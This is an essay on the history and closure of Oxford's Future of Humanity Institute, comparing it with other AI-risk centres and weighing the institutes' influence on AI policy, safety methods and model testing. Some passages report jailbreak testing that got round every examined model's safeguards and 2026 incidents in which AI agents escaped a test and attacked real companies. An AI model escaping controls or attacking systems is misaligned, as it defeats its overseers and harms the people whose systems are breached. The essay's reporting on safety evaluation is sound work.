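FHI probably would not have existed without Oxford. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes how Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, heard that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office and, according to a story told at FHI, sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received, and a small part of it paid for FHI. A philosopher working alone would have been much less likely to meet such a donor.

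Universities also have students. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre that studied how to identify the world's most pressing problems, ran a programme for economists about to start a doctorate. The programme's participants went on to Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT, among other places, and may have taken their interest in these problems with them.

Tenure, a permanent post that is hard for a university to take away, lets a professor work on an unpopular subject for decades. Tenure protected few people at FHI, where most researchers had two- or three-year contracts.

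In return, a university expects an institute to follow its rules on pay, appointments and spending. Bostrom told Ough that a Yale law graduate ended up in a junior administrative job at FHI that paid "next to nothing" because of Oxford's salary rules. He also contrasted FHI's changing research with a faculty that appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and looks for a successor 40 years later. That practice is reasonable for a faculty, since students want to read Plato every year and a bad permanent appointment lasts a long time, but it works much less well for an institute that expects to change its subject.

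The faculty and the institute also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty prized peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI prized "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's researchers could consider a year of advising ministers a great success even if they published little, while the faculty's philosophers wondered what they had been doing.

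Bostrom knew these drawbacks and still saw a case for Oxford. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, he wrote that "in this magisterial inefficiency there are spaces and hiding places". In his personal reflections, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with many holes where colourful fish can thrive, and says FHI "grew too big for its hole".

### How FHI outgrew its faculty

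In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. As FHI grew towards 40 staff, it became larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Even with money to hire new researchers, FHI still needed the faculty to process their appointments.

FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, FHI needed that many emails before it could start spending one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours, which might be tolerable for a grant of several million pounds but is absurd for a small one. Waiting for replies probably took longer than writing. This is only one example, and Sandberg doesn't say how much of the correspondence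 resulted from FHI's own mistakes.

FHI found it "nearly impossible" to hire senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty, which was a serious handicap because it wanted philosophers, engineers and biologists to work together. The hiring rules also made it very hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. Sandberg says this sometimes practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

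Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. It sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation, but FHI could no longer replace people as they left.

A hiring freeze does much more damage to an institute with short contracts than to an ordinary department. Suppose an institute has 40 people on contracts of two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly, so that 16 contracts end each year. If it extends 30 per cent of them, roughly the share that FHI extended, it keeps about 5 people and normally hires 11 replacements. Without replacements, only 12 of the original 40 remain after two and a half years. A department of 40 people with permanent posts and 30-year careers would lose about 3 in the same time.

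Sandberg had defended short contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people, and he still thinks they discouraged opportunists. But he concedes that they "really bit us once we could not hire". FHI shrank as contracts ended, without the faculty having to dismiss anyone.

### Departures and failed rescues

GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions. The timing fits, because a team could hardly have grown during the freeze. But this is FHI's explanation, and an organisation that advises governments might have wanted its own board and budget anyway. Part of FHI's decline in numbers also came from this move, and the team's work continued elsewhere.

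Other plans failed. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to pay outside software engineers. He attributed this to universities processing grants too slowly for such a fast-moving crisis. His explanation does not assume ill will, but it is more worrying than one that does, because other universities might have been just as slow.

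FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue for the institute's autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. That is understandable, since a large donor was asking the head of the university to loosen a faculty's control over an institute the donor funded. People who worry about rich funders' influence on research would want a university to be wary of such a request.

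Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who communicated too little with his staff and put his own research before FHI's relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

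Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The faculty provided a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. If FHI could function only when she worked such long days, its administration was already failing before she left.

Senior staff considered several ways to save FHI. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed management to a chief executive. The institute could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the physics faculty or left the university. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. The talks with the physicists failed. FHI's staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging them, but Ough gives no evidence for this.

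### Bostrom's email and the university's inquiry

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom joined a discussion of offensive ways of speaking on the mailing list of the Extropians, an online transhumanist group. He wrote that he liked blunt and even repugnant statements if they were correct. His example was the claim that black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he thought was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, and used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear the sentence. He has said that he apologised within 24 hours.

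Émile Torres found the email many years later. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish it, and on 9 January 2023 he released it himself with a new apology. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," he wrote. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He said it was outside his expertise whether genes also contributed to differences between groups.

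Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Some people at FHI disapproved of the apology too, and one former member called it "insensitive". Bostrom declined to answer the question about genes, which left some doubt about how much of the original claim he now rejected.

The university suspended FHI's director while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough was told that the university refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director.

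In August 2023 a representative of Oxford told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and considered his apology "sincere". He then returned to his duties. As Ough reports it, the finding did not cover whether he was the right person to repair FHI's relations with the university.

### The closure and Oxford's explanation

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. In March 2024 the AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned that FHI was closing from a university IT worker, who came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

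Oxford has said little in public. In a statement that Ough prints in full, it says that it regularly considers the "best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided on that basis to close FHI. It recognises FHI's important contribution and expects researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Oxford sent Ough the same statement in reply to his detailed questions. Bostrom's account, which Oxford has not contradicted, is more specific. He says the university closed FHI because it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and that when he asked whether the email had played any part, he was told it had not.

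Oxford could have made a stronger case for itself. A faculty has to answer for the people it employs and the money it holds, even when an institute inside it raises the money and chooses the work. FHI's staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's system, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly bill. These lapses were minor, but each made work for administrators who were already short of time.

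Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before leading CSER at Cambridge, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He has no obvious reason to take the faculty's side, since CSER has similar aims to FHI's. He worked at FHI well before the freeze, which suggests that the trouble began long before the large grants.

Sandberg's report admits much of this. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality," he writes. FHI made serious mistakes several times in dealing with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would take a message. It also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. An institute of four people can settle a problem over lunch, but one of 40 needs someone with clear authority to deal with the faculty. Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to make that change.

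Carla Zoe Cremer, who had criticized the whole field in 2021, was harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs of trouble. She said stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics.

At a 2019 brainstorming session on threats to FHI's survival, many participants suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

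### What is documented and what is guesswork

FHI and Oxford partly agree about what went wrong, despite their bitter dispute. Sandberg blames the unspent grant partly on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments, and Oxford told Bostrom that it could not manage the institute. Lack of capacity is therefore the best-supported explanation. But it does not explain why nobody found a way to increase that capacity over several years of dispute, when FHI had millions of pounds it could not spend.

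Every former member of FHI whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed its restrictions to throttle the institute. One wondered whether jealousy played a part, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a personal grudge. These people saw the effects of the restrictions firsthand but did not take part in the faculty's decisions. An Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, which is some evidence of indifference but does not show that the faculty intended to harm the institute.

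The freeze began in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. Someone consulted in a review of FHI's position before the email affair says in an online discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The scandals could still have influenced the decision to close FHI in late 2023, by making it harder for anyone at Oxford to defend the institute. The university's denial and the outcome of the inquiry count against this, but neither proves that the email had no influence.

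Another participant in the discussion sympathises with Oxford and thinks FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing FHI's proposal for a national institute for biological security. Oxford has said nothing in public that supports this explanation. University researchers often recommend policies, and CSER has done so for years without losing its place at Cambridge.

Oxford does not seem to have objected to the subject itself. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI with different people and more classical philosophy. The announcement is also consistent with a faculty that wanted AI research but could manage only a smaller group.

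### Why other centres survived

When Ough wrote about FHI's closure in 2024, GPI was the obvious contrast. It belonged to the same faculty and shared FHI's interest in the long-term future, but he found it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, also supported GPI, recommending two grants totalling £2,395,000 after an earlier one in February 2023. The money went through Oxford and an outside charity, so Oxford had no general objection to the funder. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. It is therefore no longer proof that good behaviour was enough to survive in the faculty, though its closure does not show that the faculty was hostile, since centres also close because their money runs out or their leaders move on.

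| Centre | Host | Main subjects | Students | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford's philosophy faculty | Philosophy, AI, biology and others | Funded doctoral students; no duty to teach | Closed in April 2024 |
| GPI | Oxford's philosophy faculty | Philosophy and economics | Predoctoral and summer programmes | Closed in July 2025 |
| CSER | At first CRASSH; now the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Many | Own master's degree since 2025 | Active |
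| CFI | The Institute for Technology and Humanity | Many | Two master's degrees | Active |
| CHAI | Berkeley, led by a computer science professor | Mostly computer science | Trains doctoral students | Active |

CHAI probably has the easiest relationship with its university. Russell is a professor of computer science, as most of his co-founders were, and the centre's researchers publish at the conferences that computer scientists use to judge one another. Having a senior academic in charge is not enough by itself, since Bostrom was a professor too. Russell's advantage may be that his colleagues in computer science readily accept papers on AI as research.

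The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, also helped CHAI with the problem of slow hiring by employing researchers to work with the centre. Such an arrangement combines a university's standing with some of the speed of an independent organisation. It still depends on the university's support, because an outside charity cannot renew the contracts of people the university employs.

The Cambridge centres began at CRASSH, which exists to bring disciplines together, so a group of philosophers, biologists and engineers was less unusual there than it would have been in a philosophy faculty. Since 2023 the centres have been part of a larger institute, where they can share administrators. Their degrees give Cambridge another reason to keep them, since a university that closes a centre in the middle of a course must find someone else to teach the students. Teaching cannot be the only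 reason the centres have lasted, because CSER survived for more than a decade before it offered its own degree.

These protections have drawbacks. Teaching takes time from research, and a centre that shares an institute with other subjects has to compete with them for attention. A department that welcomes AI papers may be less willing to employ someone who spends three years asking whether AI is the right problem to work on. The centres that survived fitted their universities better than FHI did, but none of them attempted quite the same work. Perhaps a university can house an institute like FHI only while it is too small for anyone to object to it.

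### Why five centres cannot settle the cause

Both of the centres that closed were in the same Oxford faculty, but this is weak evidence that the faculty was the problem. Five centres form ten possible pairs, so if two had closed at random, the chance of it being the Oxford pair would have been one in ten. Someone who compared the centres on ten unrelated traits, each shared by exactly two of them, would expect one trait to match the closures by chance.

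FHI was in a single-subject faculty, grew very quickly, suffered a public scandal and had a director who disliked administration. CHAI differed from it on most of these points, so CHAI's survival cannot show which of them contributed to FHI's closure. It is easier to rule out that reliance on one effective altruist funder was enough on its own, because CHAI also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

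Leaving a university does not guarantee success either. Sandberg says that GovAI has done well on its own, and he doubts that modern academia is the best place for the research he wants to do. But GovAI left Oxford after four years, with a reputation and a trained team. Its success shows that a group can do well after leaving a university, but it is little evidence of how GovAI would have fared without one at the start.

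Oxford's own records could answer some of the questions about FHI. If the philosophy faculty took six months to approve an appointment at FHI and just as long for a similar one elsewhere in the faculty, that would point to a shortage of administrators. If similar appointments elsewhere took only two months, the FHI staff's suspicions of hostility would begin to look well founded, but only if FHI's paperwork was no worse.

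## What the institutes have achieved and what is left for them to do

Sandberg thinks FHI did unexpectedly well for what Oxford set up as a three-year project, but could have achieved far more. The institutes wanted to make research on AI risk respectable, train people to do it, produce methods that engineers could use, and inform governments. They have had some success with each, but it is hard to separate their influence from that of progress in AI itself.

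### A respectable subject

Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics met with "sneers of derision" before they became part of ordinary debate. In 2005 hardly anyone outside a few small groups would have taken seriously a warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave that warning to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

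The timing makes it hard to give the institutes most of the credit. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since he took office in July. AI agents breaking into companies' computers can explain a change that took five months, but twenty years of philosophy can't. The share of machine learning papers that concern safety also rose fastest after 2023, by which time ChatGPT had already made AI a public concern.

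A better case for the institutes is that they had ideas ready when people wanted them. Sandberg lists existential risk, information hazards and a dozen other concepts that FHI invented or developed and that people now use without associating them with Oxford. He admits that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic, and that many of its associates elsewhere did the "lion's share" of the field-building.

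Citations are a poor measure of this success. An Oxford programme connected with FHI produced the claim that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. One of the most cited papers by FHI's researchers compared government measures against Covid-19, so its citations did little to make the study of AI risk more respectable.

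### Where the researchers went

Former staff and students of the institutes now work in most of the places where people make decisions about AI. The table lists some of the best known.

| Person | Institute | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | FHI | OpenAI; chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute; the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | FHI | Google DeepMind |
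| Jan Leike | FHI | Alignment research at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | Policy research at OpenAI |
| Jason Matheny | FHI | Research for the American intelligence agencies; president of the RAND Corporation, a think tank |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | Google DeepMind |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI | Professor at MIT |
| Dan Hendrycks | CHAI | Director of the Center for AI Safety |

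Leung is perhaps the clearest example of influence on a government. She belonged to FHI's governance programme when it began in 2017. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), a British government announcement, she reports directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and divides her time between Number 10 and the AI Security Institute. Matheny's influence had less to do with AI at first. He started tournaments in which people competed to forecast world events, which led to the discovery of "superforecasters", who predict unusually well. Researchers now use superforecasters to study why people disagree about AI risk.

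Such a list contains only successes, and nobody has published a record of everyone who worked at these institutes and what became of them. The institutes also chose people who were already able and interested in the subject, so Leung might have advised a prime minister without ever going to Oxford. Some of the spread was accidental, because the hiring freeze drove FHI's junior researchers into other organisations and new non-profits.

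The supply of trained people mattered when governments suddenly needed them. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff after about three years, drawn from AI safety organisations, universities and AI companies. Britain could hardly have hired them so quickly if nobody had worked on AI safety before 2023.

### Do today's models use the institutes' methods?

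As far as outsiders can tell, no frontier developer trains its main models in an assistance game or gives them the kind of verified shutdown module that Carey recommended. The closest method in general use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, published an influential version in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the system inferred its goal from their choices. From about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

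CHAI's work starts from the same difficulty, and FHI did related research. Companies have adopted the method of learning from people, which makes a model more useful. But in the method's usual form, the system optimizes the score it has learned as a fixed target, without the lasting uncertainty about what people want that Russell sought for safety.

The institutes may have had more influence on how people test finished models. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues recommended borrowing a practice from computer security, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The AI Security Institute does this with AI models. For example, its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules.

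The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, says that the time testers needed to find a jailbreak grew about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but the testers still got round the safeguards of every system they examined. The tests also measure only how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, not whether it would resist its owners.

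Nearly a year later, the AI Security Institute wrote in a letter, which Burnham cited, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institutes are therefore further from producing usable methods than from achieving any of their other aims, although the companies, with far more money, have not produced such methods either.

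### From a paper to a government body

There were many signs that officials were listening to FHI. Toby Ord advised the UN secretary-general's office, and a British prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN. In 2021 Ord, Leung and others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and a minister praised it in a speech. Several of FHI's junior researchers worked in government departments for a time. None of this shows that a government did anything differently, because a politician can easily quote a book without acting on it.

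In "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that outside experts should test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. One co-author, Leung, who then worked at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that does such testing. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. In April 2026 the institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other countries asked to learn from its work.

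The proposal may now spread further. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles that Burnham wants the G20 countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for the countries to discuss.

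The paper can't have been the sole cause, however. In April 2023, about three months before it appeared, Britain had announced the taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. More likely, people who knew one another were giving officials similar advice, and the paper was one written version of that advice.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted standards that governments could enforce, which Britain has not adopted. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found in September 2026 that the country still had no general law on AI. The idea has reached an official body but has not become law, and the agreements with developers are voluntary.

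More drastic proposals have had less success. The British government rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies, similar to the "off switch" that MIRI wants. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely become law, and the government did not support this one. The bill uses Bostrom's term differently from him, defining superintelligence as an AI system capable of seriously damaging Britain's security. A program that was very good at attacking power stations could fit this definition even if it were useless at everything else.

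### Did the warnings hasten what they warned about?

The institutes' arguments can unintentionally encourage people to build superintelligence. To persuade people that superintelligence is dangerous, a researcher has to persuade them that somebody could build it and that it would be extraordinarily powerful. An ambitious engineer or investor may accept all of that and decide to build it first.

Several documented links support this criticism. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, when DeepMind was new. Elon Musk had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman had recommended it on his blog in February 2015, before they helped to found OpenAI that December. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate work on AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and had been critical in the decision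 to start OpenAI.

These links vary in strength. DeepMind already existed when Hassabis spoke, so FHI did not cause its founding. OpenAI's founders had motives besides Bostrom's book, including the fear that Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, would control the technology alone. Although Altman may have enjoyed crediting a man who thought OpenAI might kill everyone, his statement is the best evidence on this point because he took part in the decision he was describing.

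One of FHI's own ideas explains why even careful founders could make matters worse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas called it the "unilateralist's curse". It applies when an action by any one group affects everybody and each group has to judge for itself whether the action is wise. Suppose that building a certain AI system would be a mistake, and that each well-meaning company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If only one company is able to build it, the chance that somebody does so is 10 per cent. If *n* companies are able to and judge independently, the chance is

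1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 41 per cent for five companies and 65 per cent for ten. Anyone who inspires another talented group to enter the field therefore adds to the danger, even if that group is as careful as the rest. FHI's researchers concluded that the groups should defer to a shared judgement or, better, set up institutions to coordinate their decisions. No such institution existed when the AI companies were founded.

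Defenders of the institutes can reply that AI would have advanced anyway. The progress of the 2010s came from faster chips, more data and better learning methods, to which the institutes contributed almost nothing. Sandberg notes that this progress surprised even people in the field. Without *Superintelligence*, some other company might have done what OpenAI did, perhaps with founders who had never considered the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the developers with the closest historical ties to the institutes' ideas, get the best safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. However, none of them did well on existential safety, and the graders share many of the institutes' views.

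Bostrom also argued for "differential technological development", which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. On this view, the order of events matters more than their dates. Suppose that without the institutes, safety research would have begun in 2024, when AI systems became realistic enough to study, and dangerous systems would have arrived ten years later, in 2034. If the institutes brought both dates forward by two years but started safety research in 2012, researchers would still have ten years with realistic systems, from 2022 to 2032, as well as ten earlier years of theory.

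The result changes if the institutes' warnings also helped to start a race. If competition shortens the second period from ten years to five, researchers gain ten years of theory but lose five years of work on realistic systems. They are worse off if they learn more than twice as much in a year with real systems as in a year without them. MIRI's leaders don't think its long theoretical programme solved the problem, which suggests that the difference may be that large.

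Nobody knows whether the institutes shortened this period, or by how much. They probably influenced who founded some of the leading companies and how those founders described their purpose. The claim that they made the technology arrive much sooner has far less support.

### Governments and companies set up their own institutes

In 2005 FHI had almost no competition. Several newer bodies now study similar questions, with better access to the most advanced models.

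| Body | Started | What it is set up to do | Access to unreleased models | Main limit on its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Test advanced models and ways of making them safer, and inform governments | Some, by agreement with developers | Needs the developers' cooperation; answers to ministers |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | Fund alignment research outside the large companies | Depends on the project | Takes some of its money from AI companies |
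| Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Study AI's effects on society and share what the company learns | Yes | Belongs to Anthropic |
| DeepMind Institute | September 2026 | Broaden public discussion of AGI | Its Google DeepMind members have it | Belongs to Google DeepMind |

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Mint reports that its budget is about £66 million a year, which is more than FHI received in its whole existence. Its December 2025 report on trends in AI gave measurements but deliberately made no policy recommendations, whereas FHI's researchers often wanted to change what governments did.

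The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, whose first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Besides money and computing power, researchers get advice from the institute's scientists, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports.

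The Anthropic Institute brings together about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks* describes the teams' earlier work. One used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could find ways to exploit them. Another studied when employees let AI agents finish a task without direct control, and the third measured which business activities Anthropic's customers automate. The new institute will also study how people could monitor AI systems that improve themselves. Jack Clark, who leads it, co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use with researchers from FHI and CSER. One of his first recruits, the economist Anton Korinek, co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation".

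The DeepMind Institute is closer to FHI's public work than to its research. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, launched it with a warning that AI must not advance faster than the means of controlling it. It will cover subjects including science, education, philosophy and human flourishing, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Its first three essays are about AI safety, economic policy and a "new utopianism". In his last book at FHI, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom also considered how people could live well if AI solved most of their problems.

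Universities still work on the subject, as Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab and the Cambridge master's courses show. But a graduate who would once have had to apply to FHI can now research it at a company, probably for much higher pay.

### What an outside institute can still offer

Anthropic makes a strong case for doing this research inside a company. In an announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026), the company points to "information available only to builders of frontier AI systems" and promises to report candidly on what it learns. OpenAI similarly told Business Today that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders usually see a model only after its release, when the company has already trained and tested it and perhaps corrected its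 worst behaviour.

The incidents of 2026 are the strongest argument on the other side. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked real companies, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents with their own models. A company that investigates such a failure also decides what to publish about it, while customers, regulators and investors are watching. Its researchers may be honest, but readers can't easily tell whether its reassurances are honest or just convenient. This is why Mint's columnist thinks it matters so much who does the evaluation.

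The AI Security Institute avoids part of the problem because it has no commercial interest in the models it tests. But its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements and, according to Mint, voice their worries about new systems only in private. The institute also serves a government that wants economic growth from AI, and Leung's job as the prime minister's adviser is to help Britain benefit from the technology as well as prepare for its effects. Researchers at independent institutes have signed no such agreements and can say publicly that a system should not exist.

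Lack of access seriously handicaps outside researchers, but some developers publish their models in full, and anyone with enough hardware can examine those without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders can therefore study fairly recent abilities, although a new danger may appear first in a model they can't examine, and the gap may be wider outside cyber security.

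FHI's researchers worked on another partial answer, which they called "structured transparency": using technology to control exactly who learns what. An inspector might, for example, test a company's model on questions the company never sees, and receive only the score, without seeing the model. This would protect the company's trade secrets and stop it from training the model to pass. But the company still has to agree to the inspection, or a law has to require it.

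OpenAI accepts that some research needs outsiders. It wants independent teams to explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans and that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". That leaves out whether a company should build its next model at all, which is the question it is least likely to pay someone to answer. Someone also has to decide what would count as reliable evidence that a much more capable system is safe, and developers who set that standard themselves have a strong incentive to choose one they can meet.

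The remaining institutes could follow FHI's practice of handing a topic over once others had taken it up. Those with few staff and little computing power would then leave routine tests of new models to governments and companies. Sandberg thinks steady, unrestricted funding matters more to this kind of research than large sums, and he warns that organisations often keep using resources after they have lost their purpose.

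In its last years, FHI began to study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues worked out what a machine would need to be conscious under each of the leading scientific theories, then checked existing systems against those requirements. AI companies have a commercial interest in the answer, because a system that could suffer would be much harder to sell.
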